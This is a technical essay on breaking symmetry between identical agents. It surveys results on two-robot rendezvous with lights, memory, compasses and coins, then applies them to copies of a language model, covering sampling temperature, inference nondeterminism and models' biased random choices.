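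Flocchini and colleagues argued that three signals are the minimum by citing a claim that two colours fail even when both robots see both lights. Viglietta's two-colour algorithm contradicts that claim, but three is still the minimum. In *Gathering Semi-Synchronously Scheduled Two-State Robots*, Otaka, Frei and Wada (2024) proved that two colours are too few for either internal or external lights, even if the robots share a unit of length and the scheduler cannot interrupt their moves.

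Asynchrony defeats every colour-only algorithm for external lights. Suppose A and B show the same colour and stand 8 apart, and their rule sends them to the midpoint. The scheduler lets A look and then pauses it. B completes two cycles, which reduce the distance to 4 and then 2, and A then walks to the old midpoint. The robots are still 2 apart and again show the same colour. (If the rule sends them anywhere else, the scheduler simply activates both together.)

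*Optimal Rendezvous L-Algorithms for Asynchronous Mobile Robots with External-Lights* (Okumura, Wada and Défago, 2018) showed that colour-only rules work again if looking and computing form one indivisible step. The rules need three colours if the robots' starting colours are prescribed and the scheduler cannot interrupt moves. If the scheduler can interrupt moves, the rules need four colours when the robots start with matching colours and five when they may start with any colours.

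Under full asynchrony, Flocchini and colleagues' twelve-signal algorithm has the robots compare their units of length. The robots first come close together, then back away until the distance between them equals the sum of their two units. The robot with the smaller unit measures this distance as more than 2 of its own units and walks to the other, which waits. If both measure exactly 2, their units are equal. The first to act then heads for the midpoint and signals the other to stay. If both set off before seeing that signal, they meet at the midpoint.

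Wada and colleagues' algorithm needs only six signals for the same task. One means roughly "I am moving, so stay where you are", and another means "I am waiting, so come to me". The other four are a starting colour and three that encode the measured distance. A robot shows the "I am moving" signal whenever it moves, so its partner can have at most one outdated plan in progress. Nobody has yet shown whether six is the minimum, and the best lower bound is three.

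### Is it better to communicate than to remember?

The table lists the main results. "Prescribed" means that both robots must start in a colour that the algorithm specifies.

| Who sees the light | Scheduler | Colours | Can it interrupt a move? | Starting colours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots | Semi-synchronous | 2 (minimum) | Yes | Any | Viglietta |
| Both robots | Asynchronous | 2 (minimum) | Yes | Any | Heriban and colleagues |
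| Owner | Semi-synchronous | 6 | No | Prescribed | Flocchini and colleagues |
| Owner | Semi-synchronous | 3 (minimum) | No | Prescribed | Wada and colleagues |
| Owner | Semi-synchronous | 3 (minimum) | Yes, but robots know $\delta$ | Prescribed | Flocchini and colleagues |
| Owner | Asynchronous, but nobody looks during a move | 4 | No | Prescribed | Wada and colleagues |
| Partner | Semi-synchronous | 3 (minimum) | Yes | Any | Flocchini and colleagues |
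| Partner | Asynchronous, but looking and computing are one step | 5 (minimum for colour-only rules) | Yes | Any | Okumura and colleagues |
| Partner | Asynchronous | 12 | No | Prescribed | Flocchini and colleagues |
| Partner | Asynchronous | 6 | No | Prescribed | Wada and colleagues |
| Partner | Asynchronous | 3 (minimum) | Yes, but robots know $\delta$ | Prescribed | Flocchini and colleagues |

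Flocchini and colleagues wrote that their results "seem to indicate" that "it is better to communicate than to remember". At the time, the robots needed six states to meet under semi-synchrony using memory and three using signals, and only signals worked under full asynchrony. Memory now also needs only three states under semi-synchrony.

The remark still holds up well, mainly because signalling requires weaker assumptions. The three-signal algorithm works from any starting colours, even if moves are interrupted and the robots have no ruler, while the three-state memory algorithm needs a prescribed start, uninterrupted moves and a ruler that never changes.

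Robots that rely on finite memory must start in a prescribed state to guarantee a meeting under a semi-synchronous scheduler. Otaka and colleagues proved that no finite number of internal states lets them meet from every start. At some point one robot must wait while the other comes to it, and the scheduler can keep activating the waiting robot. If that robot eventually moves, the scheduler can use the move to prevent the meeting. If it never moves, its finite memory must eventually repeat a state. When both robots start in that state with the same view of each other, both wait forever.

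Signals can also replace some memory. *Two-Robot Computational Landscape* (2025) considers a scheduler that eventually makes the robots take strict turns. Each robot displays a copy of its partner's colour next to its own, so the partner can read back what it would otherwise forget. Robots with external lights can then imitate any full-light algorithm with $k$ colours, using $3k^2$ colours and taking at most three times as long. Imitating a two-colour algorithm takes 12 colours, because each light must show one of two colours for the robot itself, one of two for the copy, and one of three stages of the exchange.

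Memory does slightly better than signalling in one comparison. Wada and colleagues give two four-colour algorithms for restricted asynchrony, one using lights as memory and the other using them as signals. The memory algorithm only requires that neither robot looks while the other is moving, but the signal algorithm also requires that neither looks while the other is computing. It is still unknown whether robots with a fixed amount of private memory can always meet under full asynchrony. Signals also work only if both robots give each colour the same meaning. The robots do so automatically because they run the same program, but copies of a language model may not.

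### Checking the algorithms by machine

Proofs about asynchronous robots have many cases and are easy to get wrong. Défago and colleagues therefore used a model checker called SPIN, a program that searches every possible run of a system for a failure. A plane has infinitely many positions, so they first had to make the problem finite. They proved that for algorithms that use only Stay, Midpoint and Other, and that treat all nonzero distances alike, the checker needs to track only whether the robots are in the same place. They also proved that if an algorithm works from every starting state when moves are uninterrupted, it works when they are interrupted.

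They ran three trivial algorithms and seven published ones under six schedulers. The table shows the main results. "Yes" means the robots met in every run, whatever their starting colours.

| Algorithm | One at a time | Fully synchronous | Semi-synchronous | Asynchronous, look and compute atomic | Asynchronous, move atomic | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, no light | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
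| Other, no light | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Viglietta, 2 colours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Viglietta, 3 colours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heriban, 2 colours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flocchini, 3 signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Okumura, 5 signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The results agreed with the published proofs, and the checker produced a failing run in every case already known to fail. The checker stored about 395,000 states for Heriban and colleagues' algorithm under full asynchrony and took under seven seconds on a laptop processor. The tests did not cover the six-state and twelve-signal algorithms, which use measured distances.

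Défago and colleagues also found that an asynchronous scheduler can create a kind of memory in memoryless robots. Suppose both robots follow Other. A is idle at one corner of an equilateral triangle, and B is at the second, about to walk to the empty third corner. A looks and decides to walk to B's corner, and B then leaves for the third. Now B is idle and A is about to walk to an empty corner, so the robots have swapped roles, and the scheduler can repeat this forever. Two robots that start idle could never get into this situation, because they would only walk along the line between them. The third corner comes from B's initial plan, and it keeps affecting where the robots go because one of them always has an outdated destination.

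Lights could preserve outdated colours in the same way, but Défago and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if a robot changes colour only when it sees its own colour on its partner. Viglietta's three-colour algorithm and Heriban and colleagues' two-colour algorithm both meet this condition.

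## Can turns, compasses, rulers or coins break the tie instead?

Lights and memory let a robot find out what its partner has done. Turns, compasses, rulers and coins leave the robots silent and memoryless, and each removes a different step of the impossibility proof. In that proof, the adversary rotates B's axes 180 degrees from A's, so both robots take identical snapshots and compute the same move, and the scheduler chooses whether one or both act. If the robots take turns, the scheduler can't choose how many act. A compass rules out the rotation, unequal rulers make the two snapshots differ, and coins let the robots make different moves after identical snapshots.

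### Taking turns

If exactly one robot acts in each round, the rule Other always works, because the first robot to act walks to its partner. This holds even if the scheduler is unfair and activates the same robot forever.

The robots don't need strict turns. Other succeeds in the first round in which only one robot acts, and Midpoint succeeds in the first round in which both act. A designer who knows which kind of round will occur can choose the right rule. Knowing only that one of the two kinds will occur doesn't help, since that is true of every schedule. If both robots act with probability $p$ in each round and one acts otherwise, Midpoint succeeds with probability $p$ per round and Other with probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$, Midpoint takes about 1.1 rounds on average and Other takes ten.

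A *bounded* scheduler limits how often one robot can act between two turns of the other. This does not help deterministic robots, because the schedule in the impossibility proof is already 1-fair, meaning that each robot acts at most once between two turns of the other.

Turns also help robots that need to separate. Aspnes describes a result by Flocchini and others about robots that must form a given pattern, with at least one robot on each of its points. Under full synchrony, robots that start on the same point may move together forever. If they act one at a time, they can form any pattern with more than one point. (For three or more robots, a single point is the exception, unless they can detect that several robots share a point.)

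But something has to arrange the turns. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* justifies the one-at-a-time scheduler by noting that robots that can communicate can pass around a token that gives its holder permission to act. Silent robots need an outside system to decide who moves and who waits.

### A shared north

Robots that share a sense of north can gather at the more northerly starting position. If they start equally far north, they still don't need to agree on which way is west. *The agreement power of disagreement* (Bramas, Lamani and Tixeuil, 2021) mentions an earlier result that a shared north is enough even if one robot's east is the other's west.

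For example, suppose A and B are 8 metres apart and neither is farther north. Each heads for the point 4 metres towards its partner and 4 metres north. If both act, they meet there. If only one acts, it is now farther north, so it waits and the other comes to it. The robots' views may stay mirror images until they meet. A reflection leaves every point on a line in place, whereas a half turn leaves only the midpoint. The robots can therefore choose a point on that line that also breaks the tie if only one of them arrives.

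Small compass errors can defeat the rule that the more northerly robot waits and the other goes to it. Suppose B stands 8 metres due east of A, A's north points 5 degrees too far east, and B's north points 5 degrees too far west. Each robot sees the other slightly to the north, so if both act at the same time, they swap places. Each then sees the other slightly to the south, so both wait forever.

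The robots can avoid this by first moving away from near-ties:

- If your compass shows your partner within 60 degrees of north, go to it.
- If it shows your partner within 60 degrees of south, wait.
- Otherwise, face your partner and step to your left by the distance between you.

In the example, if both robots act, A steps 8 metres north and B steps 8 metres south. B is now well south of A, so A waits and B walks to it. If only one robot steps, B ends up southeast of A, and the same thing happens. The rule works for any fixed errors of up to 10 degrees if the robots agree on which side is left and the scheduler does not interrupt their moves. With errors that small, the two readings are within 20 degrees of exact opposites, so the robots can never both go or both wait. After at most two rounds of sideways steps, one goes and the other waits.

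In *The Gathering Problem for Two Oblivious Robots with Unreliable Compasses*, Izumi, Souissi and colleagues (2012) worked out how large compass errors can be before every deterministic rule fails. They chose two-robot gathering because it is the only pattern that robots under a semi-synchronous scheduler can form with memory but not without it. Their robots may also use different units of length. The table gives the largest error of either compass, measured from a common reference direction.

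| Compass | Semi-synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error | Solvable exactly when below 90° | Solvable exactly when below 90° |
| Error can change between cycles | Solvable exactly when below 45° | Solvable below 30°, impossible from 45° |

Two compasses can differ by up to twice their individual error. If each is off by 90 degrees, one can point east and the other west, which is the half turn in the impossibility proof. In summarizing these results, Bramas and colleagues describe the angle as the difference between the two compasses, which would make the requirement look twice as strict as it is. As of 2021, they still listed the range from 30 to 45 degrees as open for drifting compasses under asynchrony.

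A compass that is always 80 degrees off is therefore more useful than one that is never more than 45 degrees off but drifts. With a fixed error, a robot that moves sideways can be sure how its next reading will change, whereas drift can cancel some of that change. The robots can still meet if the drift eventually stops and both compasses settle on the true direction, even if the robots never learn when that happened. Being memoryless helps here because the robots carry nothing over from the period when their compasses were wrong.

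### Unequal rulers

The adversary in the impossibility proof gave both robots the same unit of length. Bramas and colleagues noticed that the proof depends on this, and that robots can meet *because* their units differ.

In the simplest case, one robot's unit is twice the other's, though neither robot knows which of them has the larger unit. Each robot measures the distance $D$ in its own unit $u$ and computes

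$$\ell = \lfloor \log_2 (D/u) \rfloor .$$

Each robot goes to its partner if $\ell$ is odd and stays put if $\ell$ is even. Doubling the unit lowers $\ell$ by one, so at every distance one robot has an odd number and the other has an even one. Wada and colleagues' three-state algorithm uses the same quantity, but a robot needs memory to run it because it compares its own measurements from two times. No memory is needed here because the two robots' measurements differ at the same time.

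Suppose A's unit is 1 metre, B's is 2 metres, and they stand 8 metres apart. A measures 8 and gets $\ell = 3$, while B measures 4 and gets $\ell = 2$, so A walks to B. If the scheduler stops A when the distance is 6 metres, A measures 6 and gets $\ell = 2$, while B measures 3 and gets $\ell = 1$. Now B walks and A stays still. Only one robot moves at a time, and the distance keeps shrinking until they meet.

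The rule fails for other ratios. If B's unit were 3 metres, B would measure a distance of 8 metres as about 2.67 units and get $\ell = 1$. Both robots' values of $\ell$ would then be odd, and the robots would swap places forever if they always acted together.

Bramas and colleagues therefore give a more complicated rule for robots that know only that the ratio of their units lies between two bounds, both greater than 1. If the ratio is between 2 and 4, for example, a robot stays where it is when it measures a distance from 1 up to 2, from 8 up to 16, from 64 up to 128, and so on. When one robot's measurement falls in such a range, the other's is two to four times larger or smaller, so it falls in a gap between ranges and the robots never both stay. In the gaps, a robot either goes to its partner or takes a carefully chosen short step towards it, depending on the distance it measures and the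 side on which it sees its partner. The short steps eventually bring one robot's measurement into a range where it stays while the other comes to it.

The lower bound on the ratio limits how useful this is. Two metre sticks from the same factory almost certainly differ slightly, but the robots can use the difference only if the designer can guarantee that it exceeds some known amount. The units must also stay fixed.

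### Tossing a coin

Robots that toss coins are no longer deterministic. In each cycle, a robot tosses a fair coin and goes to its partner on heads or stays put on tails. This is the two-robot case of a rule that *The Cost of Probabilistic Agreement in Oblivious Robot Networks* (Clement, Defago and colleagues, 2008) analysed for $n$ robots. Under that rule, a robot picks another robot at random and goes to it with probability $1/n$.

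If one robot acts, the two meet when it tosses heads. If both act, they meet when exactly one tosses heads:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one acts:} \quad & P(\text{meet}) = \tfrac12 \\
\text{both act:} \quad & P(\text{meet}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12
\end{aligned}
$$

The scheduler's choice therefore makes no difference. If both robots flip tails, they stay where they are, and if both flip heads, they swap places. Either way they are in an equivalent position and try again. They meet after two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still apart after ten rounds is $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. Once they are together, "go to your partner" and "stay put" both keep them there, so they never separate.

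No other memoryless coin rule can guarantee a better chance per round. Suppose a rule sends a robot to its partner with probability $o$, makes it stay with probability $s$, and does something else with probability $r = 1 - o - s$. The adversary uses the same unit and opposite axes as before. If $o \leq 1/2$, the scheduler activates one robot, and they meet with probability $o$. If $o > 1/2$, it activates both. They can then meet only if one goes and the other stays, or if both do something else, and the probability of this is at most

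$$2os + r^2 \;\leq\; 2os + 2or \;=\; 2o(1-o) \;<\; \tfrac12 .$$

The first step holds because $r$ is smaller than $o$. Adding Midpoint to the mix therefore doesn't help, and no such rule can guarantee that the chance of the agents still being apart after $n$ rounds is below $1/2^n$.

The calculation assumes that each cycle is atomic. If a robot could toss its coin and then pause before moving, its partner might leave during the pause. The scheduler must also not see the coins when it chooses which robots to activate. Otherwise it could keep the robots apart forever by activating both when their coins match and only the robot with tails when they differ.

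The two coins must also be independent. If both robots use the same random number generator with the same starting value and always act at the same time, their coins always match and they never meet.

*Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* states that coins let two robots meet even under an unfair scheduler. The calculation above shows why, since a robot that always acts alone still has a 1/2 chance of going to its partner each time. The rule also works when moves are interrupted. If every move covers at least a distance $\delta$ or reaches its goal, each round has at least an even chance of shortening the gap by $\delta$ or closing it, and no round widens it. Robots that start 8 metres apart with $\delta$ = 1 metre therefore need at most 16 rounds on average.

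Bramas and colleagues credit Suzuki and Yamashita's original paper with a coin-tossing solution for two robots. Later work extends the idea to larger groups, where the schedule matters more. With three or more robots that cannot tell when several share a point, the general rule needs a fair and bounded scheduler. Clement and colleagues put its expected time at about $n^2$ rounds, where a round lasts until every robot has acted at least once. If the robots can count how many share each point, they can head for the largest group and toss coins only to settle ties, which reduces the expected time to order $n \ln n$.

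Clement and colleagues also studied *scattering*, the reverse task of ending up at different points. Deterministic robots cannot guarantee this either, because two robots on the same point may have identical axes and always act together. With coins, scattering takes on the order of $n$ rounds. Randomness helps with both meeting and separating, but Clement and colleagues conclude that separating is much easier.

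### Identical machines in a network

Angluin's 1980 result about leader election explains why many systems other than robots on a plane also need coins, or some other difference, to break ties. Aspnes states the argument for any network of machines that send each other messages. Two machines count as equivalent if they run the same program and each neighbour of one is equivalent to a corresponding neighbour of the other. In a ring of identical machines, all are equivalent. In a line of three, the two ends are equivalent to each other but not to the middle machine, which has two neighbours.

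As in Angluin's ring, equivalent deterministic machines that start in the same state and act simultaneously stay in equal states. If every machine is equivalent to at least one other, no machine can become the only leader. In the line of three, the middle machine has no equivalent, so it can become the leader.

Acting in step lets deterministic robots meet at their midpoint, but the same schedule prevents deterministic machines from choosing a leader.

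Coins avoid Angluin's argument because equivalent machines can get different results, but they cannot guarantee success by any fixed deadline. If a coin-tossing program always chose a leader within ten rounds, it would do so even when every coin came up heads. Replacing each toss with "heads" would then produce a working deterministic program, which Angluin's argument rules out. The robots' 1/1024 chance of failure after ten rounds can therefore shrink with more rounds but never reach zero.

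In the early 1980s, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed how machines in a ring can elect a leader by flipping coins if they know the ring's size. Each candidate draws a random number and sends it around the ring. The candidate with the largest number becomes the leader, but if several tie for it, only they draw again. With two candidates that each draw 1 or 2, a round succeeds with probability 1/2, as in the robots' coin rule.

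The machines need to know the size of the ring to tell whether a number has gone all the way round. Without this knowledge, they can elect two leaders, as Aspnes explains. Suppose a program elects a leader in a ring of $n$ machines after a certain series of coin tosses. In a ring of $2n$, both halves might toss that same series. A machine in each half would then get the same coin tosses and messages as the winner in the smaller ring, until both declared themselves leader.

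### How fast can identical users separate?

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) calculates how quickly the chance of failure can fall for identical users that share a noisy channel. It gives radio devices and "copies of the same AI model started from the same prompt" as examples. Each of $J$ users runs the same program, sees only its own results, and must finally choose a number from 1 to $J$. They succeed if all the numbers differ, so this is a splitting task.

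In the simplest case, two users repeatedly choose between two options. An option always rewards a user who chooses it alone and gives nothing if both choose it. In a method called *musical chairs*, each user picks at random until it receives a reward and then keeps that option. The chance of failure after $n$ rounds is exactly $1/2^n$, the same as for the robots' coin rule. Zhang and colleagues proved that no program can get below half of this chance, even if it adapts to everything it has observed. After ten rounds, the lowest possible chance of failure is therefore between 1/2048 and 1/1024.

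Unreliable payments slow the process down. Suppose there is only one paying option, which pays a lone user with probability $\mu$, and a user can also sit out. Each user tries the option with probability 1/2 in each round, and the first to receive a payment claims it for good. A round settles the matter only if exactly one user tries and the payment arrives, which has probability $\mu/2$. The smallest possible chance of failure, $\epsilon_n$, satisfies

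$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)^n \;\leq\; \epsilon_n \;\leq\; \left(1-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)^n .$$

At $\mu = 0.8$, this means a chance of failure between about 0.3% and 0.6% after ten rounds.

Shared randomness does not help, since all users see the same value and respond in the same way. They need private coins, but these alone are not enough. If two users draw their numbers privately and never find out whether they clashed, they fail at least half the time, and three users fail at least 7/9 of the time. The same limits apply if they use the channel but nothing they observe reveals a clash.

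In musical chairs, a user also has to remember which option it has won, whereas the robots can forget their coin tosses because their positions show the result. A splitting task is therefore harder for memoryless agents unless their surroundings show who has taken which role.

If every observation is possible both when an agent is alone on its option and when it shares that option with another agent, a fixed program with finite memory and no clock cannot bring its chance of failure down to zero, however long it runs.

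With three users and three reliable options, users coordinate faster if they remember failures. Under musical chairs, each further round eventually multiplies the chance of failure by about 2/3. Zhang and colleagues lowered this factor to about 0.36 by having each user often avoid options where it recently failed. They also proved that no program can get the factor below 1/3.

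## Are two calls to one language model really identical and memoryless?

Two copies of a language model run the same program, as the robots do, and the model keeps nothing after a call ends. But the software around a model can give it a record of earlier calls, copies can receive different prompts, and each output involves a random draw. The table compares the assumptions about the robots with language models in ordinary use.

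| Robot assumption | What holds for instances of one model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | True of the model, but software can put the past back into the prompt | An agent is memoryless only if its developer withholds old messages, notes and files |
| Anonymous | The weights are the same, but the prompts may differ | A role label can make instances act differently |
| Silent | True only if no instance can see what another writes | A shared file works like a light |
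| Deterministic | False in normal use | Proofs about deterministic programs don't apply directly |
| Disoriented | False, because instances share a language and names for the options | Matching is easier and splitting is harder |
| Atomic cycle | Often false, because the world can change during a call | An instance may act on a stale snapshot |

### Where an agent's past can survive

Calling a model does not change its weights, so the weights hold no record of what a copy did in an earlier call. Any information a copy uses about its own past must be in its prompt.

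The simplest way to give a call memory is to paste in the conversation so far. This history can be false, because Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the call includes no other record to check them against.

Providers can also store the conversation. Anthropic's version, called message threads, is still in beta, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default. Its conversation objects, which hold messages, tool calls and tool results, have no such limit, and a developer can reopen them in another session or on another device. With storage, the developer doesn't have to resend the history, but the model still has to process it. When a developer links a request to earlier responses, OpenAI charges for all the earlier text as input.

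Some products add a memory feature that carries selected notes from one session to the next. Anthropic advertises that Claude Opus 5.5 "uses memory to learn across sessions". An agent can get the same effect by writing a note to an ordinary file in one call and reading it in another. A file that only the copy that wrote it can read resembles a robot's internal light, and one that both copies can read resembles a full light.

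### Why a stateless call can still remember

Suzuki and Yamashita's general robot algorithm is a function $\psi$ of everything the robot has observed so far. A model that receives its whole history fits this description. If $o_t$ is what an agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does, the two cases are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{oblivious:} \quad & a_t = \psi(o_t) \\
\text{with history:} \quad & a_t = \psi(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).
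\end{aligned}
$$

Both calls are stateless because the function stores nothing in either case, but only the first agent is oblivious. For a language model, $\psi$ gives probabilities, and the software draws the action from them.

Suppose a phone call drops and a copy must either redial or wait. If its prompt mentions only the dropped call, it redials with the same probability every time. If the prompt adds that it has just redialled and got a busy signal, it can decide to wait.

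A copy with a wrong tool result in its history reads that result again at every later step. Oblivious robots avoid this problem because they keep no history.

Having a history also doesn't distinguish two copies if they share the same one. OpenAI lets developers continue one stored response along several branches, so copies on different branches start with the same history. They resemble the robots with unlimited memory whose records stay identical as long as they act in sync.

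A model also has a short-lived memory within each call. It writes its output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. When a Claude model stops to use a tool, the developer must send its reasoning back unchanged with the tool's result. A model working through several tool calls is therefore closer to a robot with memory than to an oblivious robot, which forgets everything between cycles.

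### What makes two copies different

A model can respond only to what its request contains. Two copies may run on different servers for different customers, but they can't use these differences to decide who goes first unless the prompt mentions them. Anthropic's example of a basic request contains no unique identifier, though the response does.

Many agent prompts contain something that differs between copies, such as a role label, a timestamp, a session identifier or the order of a list. Any such difference can make the copies act differently, but they may still give the same answer.

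Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested which changes to a prompt make a model's answers vary. They had GPT-4o answer survey questions as different fictional people, with 50 calls for each pair of person and question. For 57% of the pairs, all 50 answers were the same. Rephrasing the question and reordering the answer options raised the answers' average entropy (a measure of spread) from 0.145 to 0.562. Changes to spacing, punctuation or an opening phrase raised it by only 0.002 on average.

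A timestamp or a random session identifier probably has little effect either, unless the instructions explain how to use it. A developer could write "redial if your session number is odd, and wait if it is even". But two copies with random numbers get one odd and one even number only half the time, so this works no better than having each copy flip a fair coin. Timestamps are worse, since copies that start together may see the same time. Role labels such as Caller 1 and Caller 2 can work every time because whoever assigns them knows about both copies and makes sure the labels differ.

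### The coin in every call

A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. If one of two options scores 1 point higher than the other, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the option with the highest score.

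Each copy normally makes its own random draw, which no other copy sees, so the draw acts as a private coin. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a programmer can fix the draw with a *seed*, the starting value of a random number generator. Two copies with the same prompt and seed would draw the same tokens, unless small calculation errors changed the result.

Developers now have less control over this random sampling. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. A table that a user posted on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept other temperatures either. With these models, developers can't lower the temperature to turn off the randomness or raise it to even out the odds.

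### Why temperature zero does not make copies identical

Anthropic's guide adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 .$$

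A server handles requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. A different order shifts the token scores slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a different one may score highest. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

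Batching is therefore more likely to make copies differ the more they write. Two runs would differ at that first split only about 1.6% of the time ($2 \times 0.992 \times 0.008$), but they would produce the same 1,000 tokens less than 8% of the time, because the most common full text appeared just 78 times. So batching is a poor way to make copies choose different options, even though it can easily make two essays diverge.

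*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this with measurements of token probabilities on several kinds of hardware. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-word choice after a long chain of reasoning may vary more, because small rounding differences can change the reasoning itself, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports.

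Rounding also may not give two copies independent coin flips. Thinking Machines Lab notes that with most matrix multiplication software, a request's position in a batch does not affect its result. Two identical requests in the same batch may therefore be rounded the same way, so rounding could fail to make the copies differ when they act together.

Caching, like batch size, can make identical requests produce different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, which removes the effect of other users. Servers often store the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them for a later request. This changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the rounding. An earlier call can thus slightly affect a later one even though none of its content appears in the later prompt.

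Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the loss of speed may be why operators mostly use such methods for debugging and verification.

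### How fair is the coin?

The robots' coin rule needs each robot to go or stay with equal probability. A model's draw is random, but its probabilities may be very uneven. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that models asked for random numbers do not pick them uniformly, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg studied models' coin flips in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024).

Jang and colleagues asked six models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, making 200 separate calls to each. They also asked the models to flip a fair coin. The last two columns are calculated from their results, assuming the copies' draws are independent.

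| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Chance that two copies both pick it | Chance that two coin flips differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 60% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 1% | 42% |

Two perfectly random pickers would choose the same number 1% of the time, and two fair coins would differ half the time. Gemini 3 Flash almost always picked 42, but its coin flips were nearly fair, so we can't infer much about one task from a result on another.

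Two copies of a model take longer to get different results if their coin flips are biased. GPT-4o returned "heads" in 85% of calls. If two copies flipped until their results differed, they would still be tied after ten rounds about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for fair coins. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 might never get different results.

Newer models still have this problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. If the models did this, an attacker who targeted the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. The attacker would instead succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) found that models without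 a randomising tool still made nearly the same choice every time in a game that calls for unpredictability.

Much of the unevenness comes from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. OLMo 2's developers published the model at every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure how much probability each version put in the wrong place. The figure rose from 24% after basic training to 32%, 41% and finally 44% during instruction training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 usable pairs of models before and after such training, and in every pair the instruction-trained model was less uniform.

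Several obvious remedies don't work. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 points or more between the top two scores on some tasks. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on a model they ran themselves, and it still failed, often without giving a usable answer. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls. Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the right probabilities for a game and then fail to act on them.

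Asking for many values in one call can give better proportions, but the order is still predictable. When GPT-4o listed 20 coin flips, the proportions of heads and tails were nearly right, but the model tended to alternate between them, and the order was almost the same in every call. Two copies that worked through their own lists would therefore keep choosing the same side. A test of whether copies can separate therefore has to use independent calls, as *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) argues for random sampling in general.

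Showing a model its past choices causes a similar problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* reports that models then alternated, filled quotas or stuck to one option. Two copies that started with the same choice and then alternated would never choose differently.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the model. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose whole numbers from −10 to 10 almost uniformly in English, but its choices collapsed completely in Chinese. Most models did much better when asked for a random four-digit PIN. Developers therefore have to test the model's randomness with the exact prompt their agents will use.

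### Giving each copy a real random number

The easiest remedy is to put a random number into each prompt. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose one of seven colours at random. The model multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.5 and rounded down to 4. Counting from 0, it then took the colour at position 4, which was purple. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights did this deterministic calculation well enough that their choices among ten digits passed a test of uniformity. Each copy needs its own number, though, because two copies given 0.639 will both choose purple.

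A model can also write and run code that generates a random number, but Gu and colleagues found that the system running the code could return the same results each time, possibly because it reset the generator to the same seed. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed helped, although Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Even with the time as the seed, some numbers could come up too often when several calls ran almost simultaneously, which is when identical copies most need different numbers. Asking a model to make up the seed doesn't solve the problem, because models also choose some seeds more often than others.

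Gu and colleagues suggest a single random number service that would store its position in its sequence between calls and give each caller a new value. The agents themselves could then remain memoryless.

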